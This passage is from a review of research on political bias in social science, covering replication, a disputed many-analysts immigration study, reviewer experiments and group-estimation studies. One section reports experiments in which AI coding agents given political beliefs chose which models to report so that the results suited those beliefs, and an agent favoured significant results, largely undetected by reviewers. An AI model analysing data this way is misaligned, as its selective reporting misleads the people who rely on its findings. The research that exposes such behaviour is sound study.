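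According to Crawford, the authors replied that people would be unlikely to demand such proof before supporting gender diversity, and that large social interventions often rest on small-scale observations. They accuse the critics of a double standard in the first point and defend acting under uncertainty in the second, but neither point provides the missing evidence.

Ditto and colleagues doubted that new conservative researchers would be any less partisan than the liberals already in the field. They expected the literature to divide, with each side defending its own methods and attacking the other's. Duarte and colleagues replied that they wanted non-liberals to act as a check on the majority, not to cancel it out. The outcome probably depends on whether the two sides can agree on what would settle a dispute.

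### Do left-leaning findings fail more often?

If liberal reviewers accept weak studies because they like the conclusions, left-leaning findings should be less likely to replicate. In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, Reinero and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction through an adversarial collaboration that included Crawford. They used 194 psychology articles whose findings other teams had tried to replicate, with more than 1.3 million participants across the replications. Psychology doctoral students rated the political slant of the original abstracts, and then a politically varied online sample of Americans did the same. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

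Liberal or conservative slant was unrelated to whether a finding replicated, regardless of which set of raters judged the slant or what their own politics were. Slant was also unrelated to how often other researchers cited an article and to the size of its original effect. Statistical robustness consistently predicted replication. There was modest evidence that findings with a strong slant, whether liberal or conservative, replicated less often.

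Few of the articles had a political slant, which weakens the test. Honeycutt and Jussim worked backwards from the published percentages and estimated that the doctoral students had classified about 20 articles as left-leaning and 4 as right-leaning, out of 101 they considered politically relevant. The online raters classified only about 6 of all 194 articles as left-leaning and about 4 as right-leaning. Some classifications were also odd. The left-leaning articles included one on whether reading literary fiction helps people understand others' minds, and the right-leaning ones included a study of erotica.

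With 20 left-leaning articles and 77 neutral ones, the study could reliably detect only a large difference in replication rates. If about half of all findings replicate, the two groups' rates would have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Finer ratings of slant would make smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. The study is therefore evidence against left-leaning research replicating much less often than neutral research, but it could easily have missed a modest gap.

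Honeycutt and Jussim think its conclusion is probably right anyway, because peer review is so noisy that politics would hardly affect replication. Their further claim that scholars of political bias had never predicted otherwise is too strong. Duarte and colleagues, Jussim among them, opened their article with psychology's failed replications and fraud cases, and suggested that a lack of political diversity was an overlooked cause of failure. Brandt and Proulx were more careful in their commentary. They saw no sign that liberal research produced more false positives, and thought the problem was how researchers interpret sound data.

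Honeycutt and Jussim proposed the narrower hypothesis that left-leaning studies are overrepresented among famous findings that failed to replicate. They identified 18 papers with at least 1,000 citations whose findings other researchers had failed to replicate in work published between 2012 and 2016. By their count, six supported egalitarian views about group differences, one supported environmentalism and one was a borderline case. They compared these numbers with the share of left-leaning studies in Reinero's sample, which was 20% or 3% depending on the raters. Of 16 overlapping statistical tests, 12 were significant at the conventional threshold.

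This result is fragile. Eight of the 12 significant tests use the 3% figure, which came from different raters applying a different standard. Honeycutt and Jussim classified the 18 papers themselves, and one of those they counted as egalitarian studied people's tendency to sort things automatically into good and bad. If two of the six egalitarian papers were reclassified as neutral, four would remain, about the number expected at a base rate of 20%. Honeycutt and Jussim also did not examine famous findings that replicated, so left-leaning studies might be common among famous failures only because they are common among famous studies. They acknowledge this possibility and would regard it as another form of bias.

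### Slant in how researchers describe people

Eitan and colleagues (2018) looked for political slant in wording rather than in replication rates. As Honeycutt and Jussim describe the study, 934 laypeople rated 306 conference abstracts about liberals or conservatives. The abstracts portrayed conservatives more negatively than liberals and more often tried to explain conservatism than liberalism. Both differences were modest, and neither was related to whether the work later appeared in a journal.

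Before the results were out, Eitan and colleagues asked scientists to forecast them. The scientists correctly predicted the direction of both differences but overestimated their size. Even people who know the field well can thus exaggerate its slant, perhaps partly because of anecdotes about blatant cases.

Researchers' choice of what to explain is better evidence of bias than a negative portrayal, which might be accurate. Researchers who see only one group as puzzling will look for causes only in that group. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld cited a published statement that conservatives have more grey matter in the right amygdala, a brain region that helps process threats, and may therefore be more sensitive to danger. He noted that the same data would support the statement that liberals have less grey matter there and may be less sensitive to danger.

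### What replication cannot detect

A replication checks whether the same method produces the same result, so a finding based on a loaded measure can replicate every time. People who disagree with environmentalist slogans will probably get high "denial" scores in the next study too. To expose the problem, researchers have to change the measure. Carney and Enos did this in 2017 with questions used to measure resentment of Black Americans, such as whether Black people should work their way up without special favours. When the questions named other groups, including Lithuanians and Albanians, average resentment was higher. The original questions apparently measured something broader than attitudes to Black people, perhaps including a general dislike of government help.

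Replicating a finding does not correct interpretations that go beyond it. Experiments published in 1995 suggested that Black students do worse on tests when they fear confirming a negative stereotype. Many readers took them to show that Black and white students would score equally without this fear. But Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, point out that the experiments did not test that claim, so even a perfect replication could not support it.

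Replication also cannot make up for studies that were never run. In the 1990s Altemeyer looked for authoritarians on the left, found none and compared them to the Loch Ness monster. According to Honeycutt and Jussim, social psychologists began to study left-wing authoritarianism systematically only in 2018, and have since found that authoritarianism is about as common on the left as on the right.

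Readers also can't see unpublished results. The political scientist L. J. Zigerell found 17 experiments on racial bias in nationally representative American surveys. White respondents showed bias against Black people in only one, and 13 of the 17 results had never been published. Journals often reject studies that find no effect, which could explain many of these cases without political bias. It doesn't explain why most of the experiments in which Black respondents favoured Black people also went unpublished.

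In Honeycutt and Jussim's model, political bias can affect successive stages of research: who enters the field, which questions they ask, how they measure things, how they interpret the results, what they suppress, what they cite and, finally, what textbooks and handbooks present as accepted knowledge. Honeycutt and Jussim call the last stage canonization. Small biases at each stage could add up to a misleading textbook even if every study in it replicated.

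The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. On citations, Honeycutt and Jussim compare two papers on hiring in science. One found bias against women in a single experiment with 127 participants and received 1,470 citations between 2015 and late 2019. The other found bias in favour of women in five experiments with 873 participants and received 194 over the same period. But Honeycutt and Jussim chose this pair themselves. Reinero and colleagues found no link between slant and citations in a sample they had not selected for the purpose. Citation bias may be confined to a few heated topics that make up very little of that sample.

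### Scientific norms and the 3-to-1 guess

Jay Van Bavel and colleagues reply that scientific norms and institutions limit the damage, whatever researchers' politics are. In the Scientific American article *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, Reinero and Van Bavel argue that scientists care more about discoveries, publications and promotion than about partisan fights. They call peer review "almost perfectly engineered to root out groupthink". They say groupthink tends to occur when people in a room feel pressure to agree with a powerful leader. Reviewers work separately and anonymously, and often disagree about a paper's strengths and flaws.

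Honeycutt and Jussim answer by listing failures of peer review. For example, only about half of psychology's findings replicate, and journals have rejected papers they had already published when researchers resubmitted them under the names of less prestigious institutions. But these failures mostly show that peer review is unreliable, not that it favours the left. Honeycutt and Jussim also argue that career incentives can work against the norms, because academic success depends on colleagues' approval.

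A more basic problem with Reinero and Van Bavel's argument is that anonymous, separate reviews protect reviewers from pressure to conform, but not from a blind spot they all share. Reviewers may disagree about a paper's statistics or writing while all accepting the same political assumption.

Honeycutt and Jussim guess that scrutiny of political topics becomes inadequate when the political majority in a field outnumbers the minority by around 3 to 1. They stress that this is speculation, that the minority might need to make up 15% or 35% of the field instead of 25%, and that the threshold may vary by topic.

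A simple calculation gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold. Suppose a journal picks three reviewers at random. If 6% of the field is conservative, the chance that at least one reviewer is conservative is 1 − 0.94³, or 17%. That chance rises to 27% if 10% of the field is conservative, and to 58% if 25% is. The rise is smooth, and even a small increase from a low level helps, provided that conservative reviewers feel free to object. If moderates object to the same flaws, the 15% of Inbar and Lammers' respondents who were moderate or conservative would give a 39% chance.

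Economics has about three Democrats for every Republican, which puts it at the guessed threshold, while sociology is far beyond it. One way to test the guess would be to compare how quickly the two fields correct errors on topics they both study, such as immigration or inequality, although they also differ in methods and training.

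## Whether researchers' politics change their analyses and reviews

Published papers are poor evidence of how politics affects research, because readers see only the questions and methods the researchers settled on. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) found in *Political language in Economics* that the wording of economics articles correlated with the economists' party leanings. But economists of different parties may write differently partly because they study different subjects. A better test is to give researchers with different politics the same question and data, and compare their answers.

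### One question, 71 teams

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran such a many-analysts study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 158 researchers in 71 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, such as health care and unemployment benefits. Every team first reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries that had found no effect. They then extended the analysis however they thought best, using international surveys from 1985 to 2016.

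The teams submitted 1,253 estimates of how much the probability that people support the programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Leaving out the top and bottom tenths, the estimates ranged from a fall of 7.1 percentage points to a rise of 5.2.

Before seeing the data, the researchers said whether their country should relax or toughen its immigration laws. On a scale from 0 (toughen) to 6 (relax), nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. The 2022 paper concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain why their results varied.

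George Borjas, a Harvard economist, and Nate Breznau, one of the original organisers, reanalysed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) and came to the opposite conclusion. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. The two extremes were only about 3 percentage points apart.

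The contrast was clearer among statistically significant results. The anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and significant 11.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the pro-immigration teams. Estimates were positive and significant 3.7% of the time for anti-immigration teams and 5.9% for pro-immigration teams. But these are percentages of estimates, not teams, and some teams submitted more than 36 estimates. There were only nine anti-immigration teams, so one or two that submitted many estimates could have produced most of their significant negative results.

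Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. That is a large gap in this study, equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

In their supplementary materials, Borjas and Breznau report almost no correlation (−0.08) between researchers' preferences on immigration policy and the findings they expected. Adjusting for expectations did not change the result, so if there was a bias, it came from preferences. But it isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would prefer. A commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because it might weaken support for welfare.

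### How politics could affect the choice of model

All the teams had the same data, but they had to decide how to analyse it. They could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net migration per year. They could analyse attitudes to each programme separately or combine them into one index. Borjas and Breznau focused on these two decisions and three others: which countries to include, whether to use the 2016 survey, and whether to use a multilevel model, which accounts for similarities among people surveyed in the same country and year.

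The teams used 58 combinations of these five choices. Borjas and Breznau took the average estimate for each combination as the result to expect from that method. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive. Measured by these averages, the gap between the two kinds of team was 0.058, or 68% of the adjusted gap of 0.085.

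That figure probably overstates how much the five choices matter. If only one team used a combination, the "expected" result is that team's own average, which includes the effect of everything else the team did. To find out whether a combination itself lowers estimates, researchers would need to see what moderate and pro-immigration teams get when they use it.

The importance of model choice also explains why the 2022 paper found no effect of politics, since its analysis adjusted for the methods each team had used. If a team's politics affects its results only through its choice of method, comparing teams that used the same method removes the effect entirely. Borjas and Breznau are right that the 2022 analysis could not rule out this kind of political bias.

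Participants in the experiment also graded one another's methods. Four or five reviewers read a description of each design without knowing which team had written it or what results it had produced. Moderate teams scored highest, with a standardised average of 0.35, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. However, reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, which are not always better.

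The organisers assigned the reviews at random, which gave every team a similar mix of reviewers but did not remove any bias that most reviewers shared. Borjas and Breznau are therefore not quite right to say that random assignment means the reviewers' politics could not have affected these averages. But the reviewers leaned heavily pro-immigration and gave their lowest scores to pro-immigration teams, so simple favouritism is unlikely to explain the scores.

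### The reanalysis

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion. They traced the result to three modelling decisions, the most important of which concerned academic discipline.

Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into narrow categories by their members' disciplines, and their model gave each category its own baseline. If a category contains only one team, the baseline fits that team's average exactly, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of politics. This excluded four teams from the comparison, and their 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis of political bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl included these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

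The other two decisions concerned how to construct the outcome and how much weight to give each estimate. Borjas and Breznau had departed from the 2022 paper on both, and going back to its methods also made the effect indistinguishable from zero. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models, according to the blog post, which quotes their comment. The effect was significant in only three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

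Auspurg and Brüderl were also suspicious because the large gap appeared only after the adjustment for discipline. Researchers usually add controls to check whether an effect has some other explanation, and the effect often shrinks, but here it more than doubled. That can legitimately happen when two influences partly offset each other. Suppose pro-immigration teams get estimates 0.08 higher than anti-immigration teams in the same discipline, and political scientists get estimates 0.10 lower than sociologists. If 80% of the pro-immigration teams are political scientists but only 30% of the anti-immigration teams are, the plain averages will differ by just 0.03. Comparing teams within each discipline would correctly show the full 0.08 difference.

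But this explanation works only if the two influences offset each other, and researchers who propose it should say why they would. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline because training may shape both people's politics and their methods. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, the pair did not explain why discipline should conceal the effect of politics. Without that, chance is a serious alternative explanation, since a researcher can choose among many sets of controls and some will produce a significant result by luck. Adjusting for discipline also splits nine anti-immigration teams among many categories, so a few comparisons can determine the result.

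Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the alleged coding error was not an error and that nothing in the comment required them to correct their conclusions. They pointed out that they had acknowledged the small sample and the use of data collected for another purpose. The original paper had called its evidence exploratory and warned that the size of the effect was uncertain.

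The reply answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of fragility. Sorting teams into narrow categories can be a deliberate choice, so *error* may be the wrong word for it. But if adding four of the 71 teams back to the comparison makes the result disappear, the result is fragile whether or not anyone made a mistake. Four teams can matter this much partly because the sample is small.

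In a preprint of the reply from June 2026, Breznau and Borjas in turn suggested that Auspurg and Brüderl's checks might be biased, because the two had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with all of them. That record is a reason to look closely at which models Auspurg and Brüderl chose, but it could also arise if they only check studies they already doubt. It doesn't affect whether the four teams belong in the comparison.

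Borjas and Breznau also tested robustness by running 883 models, and found an effect of politics in 88.2% of them, though at a looser threshold than usual (p < 0.10). PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results* reports that this exercise convinced Breznau, who had originally doubted the correlation. The 883 models combined choices that Borjas and Breznau had already made, whereas Auspurg and Brüderl tried other ways of coding discipline and weighting the estimates. Neither percentage is a tally of independent tests, because all the models use the same 71 teams, and each percentage depends on which models the researchers include.

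Auspurg and Brüderl make the stronger case about the gap of 0.085, which is too fragile to rely on. Politics may still have had an effect. With nine anti-immigration teams, the study could easily have missed a modest bias, and some researchers may have hidden unpopular views from the organisers. Despite its title, the blog post takes a similar position, that immigration research may be biased but this study failed to show it. A City Journal article about "our new paper" likewise described the average impact of the skew as small.

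### Why the study does not compare like-minded and mixed teams

Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes viewpoint diversity in universities, published a commentary that took the study as substantial evidence for politically mixed research teams, though it acknowledged that Borjas and Breznau had not said this themselves. Even if their result were solid, it would show that teams with different politics get different answers, not that a mixed team gets a better one.

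Borjas and Breznau's classification of the teams makes this hard to test. A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing the laws. Any other team counted as anti-immigration if at least one member wanted tougher laws. A pair with one supporter and one opponent of immigration would therefore be an "anti-immigration team". Two trios that each had one opponent and two strong supporters were "pro-immigration teams". The moderate teams had no opponents of immigration, so their higher scores from reviewers are not evidence for mixing opponents and supporters.

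A different classification would not solve the problem. There were few opponents of immigration, and nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so nobody can say which teams were more accurate.

### Analysts with assigned opinions

Borjas and Breznau could not assign researchers their politics, so any difference between the teams might reflect something else about them. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, avoided this problem by using AI agents, programs that write and run their own statistical analyses. They gave each agent a short statement of belief for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not tell it to reach a particular result. Each agent tried ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

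Among the 42 human teams that Miao and colleagues counted as having a clear stance, the two sides' estimates differed by 0.028. Agents with opposite beliefs differed by 0.020, 72% as much. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that no real relationship remained, the two sides still differed by 0.008. Agents with opposite beliefs also differed on three other questions, including whether coffee is good for people's health.

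Miao and colleagues could watch the bias develop, which Borjas and Breznau could not do with human teams. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next. When a simple model suggested that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent accepted the result, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. At the end, the agents chose to report models that suited their beliefs, which widened the gap further.

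Checking the finished analyses did not expose this bias. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and it passed the two sides at similar rates. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked 40 of the analyses, and in 78% of these, most reviewers found no major error. The analyses were defensible individually, and the bias lay in which one the agent had chosen. A politically opposed reviewer would have the same difficulty detecting it, unless they could see the rejected models or run alternatives.

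This experiment shows how a preference can influence an analysis that looks honest, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens with people. An agent given a political identity may act it out more consistently than a human researcher would. Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4, but later models may behave differently. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, warn that specific findings about AI agents tend to date quickly.

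In their own tests, Gunsilius and colleagues found selective reporting unrelated to politics. On data from the same immigration debate, an agent running GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was statistically significant, even though it explicitly tried to restrain its search. Human researchers have a similar incentive because journals prefer significant results. A politically mixed team might not resist this pressure, since members on both sides want to publish.

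### Reviewers and welcome conclusions

Reviewers may also judge a method by the conclusion it leads to. Researchers can test this by sending reviewers the same study with different conclusions. Borjas and Breznau describe two such experiments.

In *Publish or Politic* (1975), Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz randomly gave psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. In one version, the activists had greater well-being than other students, and in the other they had less. The versions were otherwise identical. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when it favoured the activists.

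In *Ideological biases in research evaluations?* (2022), Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. They randomly varied whether its conclusion had left-liberal implications. Researchers who read the left-liberal conclusion judged the research design to be better, although it was the same in both versions.

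The Norwegian result is the more worrying one for a like-minded field because it concerns the participants' average judgement. Recruiting more reviewers from the same population would not remove a lean in that average.

But a reviewer who rates the same method differently depending on its results may be fair, because an unexpected result can be a reason to suspect a flaw. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that activists have greater well-being, and thinks a study is as likely to be sound as flawed. Sound studies find the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 50% of the time. The reviewer should then put the chance that the study is sound at 62% if it finds greater well-being, but only 26% if it finds less. A reviewer with no prior opinion about activists' well-being would put it at 50% either way.

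The reviewer's extra suspicion is therefore justified if the 90% confidence came from earlier evidence. If it came from sympathy with the activists, the reviewer has treated a political preference as evidence. When a whole field shares that sympathy, its members will all be too suspicious of the same studies and too trusting of the others.

The two experiments also don't show how many errors politics causes reviewers to miss. A reviewer might find every fault in a study whose findings they like and still score it generously, or might read it less carefully and miss some. Ratings can't distinguish these cases, but planting errors in the study and counting how many reviewers catch could. Any effect on published research was also too small for Reinero and colleagues to detect in replication rates. The reviewers in these experiments judged the work individually, so the results don't show whether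 a politically mixed panel would have caught more errors than a like-minded one.

Reviewers can't reward a study for reaching a conclusion they like if they don't know the conclusion. In the immigration experiment, they saw only a description of each method. Some journals similarly offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers have any results. Registered Reports also limit researchers' freedom to keep trying models until they like the answer. But reviewers can still favour a method because they can guess what it will find.

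## Experiments comparing like-minded and mixed groups

In an experiment, researchers can decide who exchanges views with whom and ask questions with known answers, which are both hard to do in a working profession. But most participants are members of the public, who spend a few minutes on unfamiliar questions. Experts who know their subject and have a reputation to protect may behave differently.

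### Estimates among political allies

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested whether political allies make one another's estimates worse. They recruited 1,120 Democrats and Republicans and put them in single-party groups of 35. The questions were factual but politically charged, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Everyone first answered alone. In the experimental groups, participants then twice saw the average answer of four other members and revised their own. Control groups could also revise twice but saw nobody else's answers.

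In the experiment with real people, individual answers became 35% more accurate, according to the university's press release, *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019). The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although Democrats and Republicans never saw each other's estimates. There had been good reason to expect harm, because if the most partisan members are also the most stubborn, the others will move towards them and the group will drift further from the truth. The survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes a simulation in which Becker and colleagues made this assumption and got that result.

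The 35% figure could partly reflect people moving towards their group's average. This makes them more accurate as individuals even if the average itself stays where it was, because a crowd's squared error is never larger than that of its typical member. But the averages improved too. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), who repeated the experiment with AI agents in a paper also titled *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, analysed the human data as well. They found that over the eight questions, the error of a group's average fell by about 33% of the true value, so if the right answer was 100, the average typically moved 33 closer to it.

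An average can improve this way if the people who start closest to the truth revise least. Suppose unemployment is 5% and three Republicans guess 6%, 8% and 16%, for an average of 10%. If all three move halfway to the average, their guesses become 8%, 9% and 13%, and the average stays at 10%. If the first two are confident and keep their guesses while the third moves halfway, the average falls to 9%. Becker and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier experiment on non-political questions, and it apparently holds even when everyone in the group shares a political bias.

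These experiments show that like-minded groups can learn, but they had no mixed groups, so they don't show whether like-minded groups learn as much as mixed ones. Whether mixing would have helped probably depends on the question. For example, both parties overestimated unemployment under Obama, Republicans by more. A mixed group would have started out more accurate than the Republicans but less accurate than the Democrats. Mixing can help more on questions where the parties err in opposite directions.

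### Mixed groups and a climate graph

Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) compared like-minded and mixed groups in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*. They showed people a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast the amount in 2025. The long-term trend was downward, but the graph ended with a short rise that could mislead people who focused on the latest figures. Before seeing anyone else's answer, 74% of liberals and 61% of conservatives correctly forecast a decline.

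Groups of 40 then revised their forecasts twice, with each member seeing the average answer of four others. In groups with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, 88.3% of the conservatives ended up with the right trend, compared with 71.3% in all-conservative groups. Liberals did about equally well in both kinds of group.

This is among the most direct evidence for mixed groups, but it has three weaknesses. First, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola ran only five all-conservative groups, and ran them separately from the mixed ones, so people were not randomly assigned to one kind of group or the other. Second, the experiment used only one question. Third, liberals were better at that question from the start. About 67% of the members of a mixed group began with the right trend, compared with 61% in an all-conservative group, so conservatives in mixed groups may have benefited from having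 more accurate groupmates rather than from political variety itself.

Guilbeault, Becker and Centola also report that conservatives did not improve significantly in like-minded groups. But the proportion who were right rose from about 59% to 71%, and with only five groups, their statistical test could hardly have detected an improvement. Even if every group improves, an exact version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The conservatives probably learned something from one another, and learned more in mixed groups.

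In some of the mixed groups, the screen also showed the logos of the two parties or the ideology of each neighbour. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola report that these reminders reduced learning about the trend. But conservatives' average error fell by almost the same amount with the reminders (0.56 or 0.57 million square kilometres) as without them (0.57 million). Among conservatives who revised alone, it fell by 0.33 million. The harm from the reminders is therefore less certain than the benefit of seeing other people's answers.

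### Group polarisation

Free discussion can instead push like-minded people further toward the views they already hold. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie report an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado, some from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group contained people from only one of the cities and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and members of each group came to agree with one another more. The shift appeared even in anonymous statements of opinion, so people were not just pretending to agree.

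After discussion, a group that already leans one way leans further in the same direction, which psychologists call group polarisation. One explanation is that members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, including some they had not thought of. Another is that people want to be seen as good members of the group, so they adjust their views once they learn what the others think. People may also hold a view more firmly after learning that others share it.

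A group can become more extreme and more accurate at once, for example by moving from 70% to 90% confidence in a true claim. The Colorado study cannot show whether discussion made anyone's judgement worse, because questions about civil unions or affirmative action have no agreed correct answers. It does show that members' opinions became less varied, and a group needs varied opinions if someone is to notice its mistakes. The study also had no mixed groups for comparison.

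*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015) reports an experiment in Finland in which people were asked their views on immigration, then randomly assigned to like-minded groups or to groups with four supporters and four opponents. All the groups followed rules meant to keep discussion fair and informed. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with other opponents, and people learned about the same amount in both kinds of group. The study suggests that good rules can prevent polarisation, but it cannot prove that the rules were responsible because every group had them.

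Polarisation also does not seem to be the normal result when similar people talk. In the laboratory experiment *Deliberation in group decisions*, people who had behaved selfishly talked either with one another or with more generous people about how to share money. Discussion made their choices less extreme in both cases, with a larger change in the mixed groups. The effect disappeared when they went back to deciding alone.

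### Why the results differ

The estimation experiments differed from the Colorado study in at least three ways. First, participants saw only an average, so they could not argue with each other, and they did not need each other's approval. Second, the researchers paid them for accuracy, and Becker warned in the press release that groups might behave differently if they wanted to stir up controversy. Third, the questions had factual answers. Somebody who remembers the unemployment figure has a reason to hold firm, and such people pull the average towards the truth. Nobody has that kind of reason to hold firm on whether civil unions are right. Because the studies differed in all three ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

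In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021) assigned 900 people to politically mixed groups of 20 and asked them whether news items were true. The experiment varied only whether group members exchanged yes-or-no answers or probabilities. Judgements improved in both kinds of group, but they improved more in the groups that exchanged probabilities.

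Probabilities help because they show how sure people are. Suppose 12 of 20 members think a story is 55% likely to be true and the other eight think it is 10% likely. A yes-or-no vote would produce a 60% majority for "true", but the average of their probabilities is 37%, which suggests the story is probably false.

The form of the answers also affected the gap between the parties. Republicans initially trusted more of the stories than Democrats did. At the end, a gap of 14 percentage points remained in the groups that exchanged yes-or-no answers, but the parties no longer differed significantly in the groups that exchanged probabilities. All these groups were politically mixed, so bringing the parties together was not enough to close the gap.

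In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks to find out whether a group does better when everyone has equal influence or when a few members have more. The answer depended on the group's first guesses. Equal influence worked better when these formed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, and unequal influence when most were low and a few were extremely high, as often happens when people estimate quantities.

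Suppose the right answer is 10, and nine people guess 10 while one guesses 100. The plain average is 19. If a randomly chosen member's guess instead gets a third of the weight and the plain average gets the rest, the group's answer improves to 16 nine times out of ten, when that member guessed 10, and worsens to 46 one time in ten, when the member guessed 100.

This example also shows why the scoring rule matters. Almaatouq and colleagues counted how often the group's answer came closer to the truth, and by that measure unequal influence does better 90% of the time. But it also doubles the expected squared error, from 81 to 162, because the rare failure is so large. They acknowledge that other scoring rules could favour a different arrangement. A group that forecasts disasters may care more about avoiding a rare but enormous error than about making frequent small gains.

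The finding by Almaatouq and colleagues means that two experiments comparing like-minded and mixed groups can conflict just because their questions produced differently shaped distributions of guesses, although their own study did not compare such groups. Eight questions on American politics and one on sea ice are too few to rule this out, so neither experiment supports a general rule about which kind of group estimates better.

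### Spotting false news

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared like-minded and mixed crowds at a task closer to error detection. The researchers used 207 news articles from a set that Facebook supplied after its software had flagged them for fact-checking. They asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 articles each from only the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched every article in full. The researchers then combined the Americans' ratings into simulated crowds of 26 that were all Democrats, all Republicans, or half of each.

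When participants could see who had published the articles, a politically balanced crowd rated a true article above an untrue one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure penalises doubting true articles as well as believing untrue ones, so a crowd that distrusted everything would score no better than chance.

Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than crowds of Republicans did. But they did not significantly outperform the balanced crowds, either in how closely their ratings followed the fact-checkers' (p = 0.35) or in telling true articles from untrue ones (p = 0.18). Replacing half the Democrats with Republicans therefore caused little measurable loss of accuracy. Allen and colleagues explain that the weaker raters' errors tend to cancel out in a large enough crowd, much as the formulas for correlated errors predict.

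Political balance reduced performance only slightly even when one party was worse at the task, but the balanced crowd did not beat the better party. Its advantage is that an organiser does not need to know in advance which party will do better. The choice between a balanced crowd and a single party mattered more in small crowds. Democrats alone needed only about half as many raters to agree with the fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, and most expert panels have far fewer than 26 members.

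The benchmark was the judgement of fact-checkers, who may be biased themselves. In a poll that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers were biased. If the fact-checkers lean left, crowds of Democrats get credit for sharing that lean. All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and their ratings differed most on political news. However, Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did even on non-political articles, which is harder to explain by political bias in the benchmark.

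The difference between the parties may also depend on the material. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports an exploratory analysis of crowd workers who judged the truthfulness of politicians' statements. The analysis found no evidence that the workers' party affected their errors, or that they were more generous to statements from their own side.

Participants in both studies worked alone, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. The results therefore don't show whether members of a mixed group would correct one another if they talked.

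### Facts that only one member knows

Groups that do talk can fail in a different way, by not pooling what their members know. Researchers study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member has part of the information and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine it. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. They gave groups of four students descriptions of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When that candidate's strengths were divided among the members, most groups chose someone else, although together they still had all the information.

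A hypothetical panel of three is choosing between candidates A and B. B has three strengths, all known to everyone on the panel. A has six, but each panellist knows a different two. Each panellist therefore counts three strengths for B and two for A, and prefers B. If they pooled what they knew, they would count six for A and choose A unanimously.

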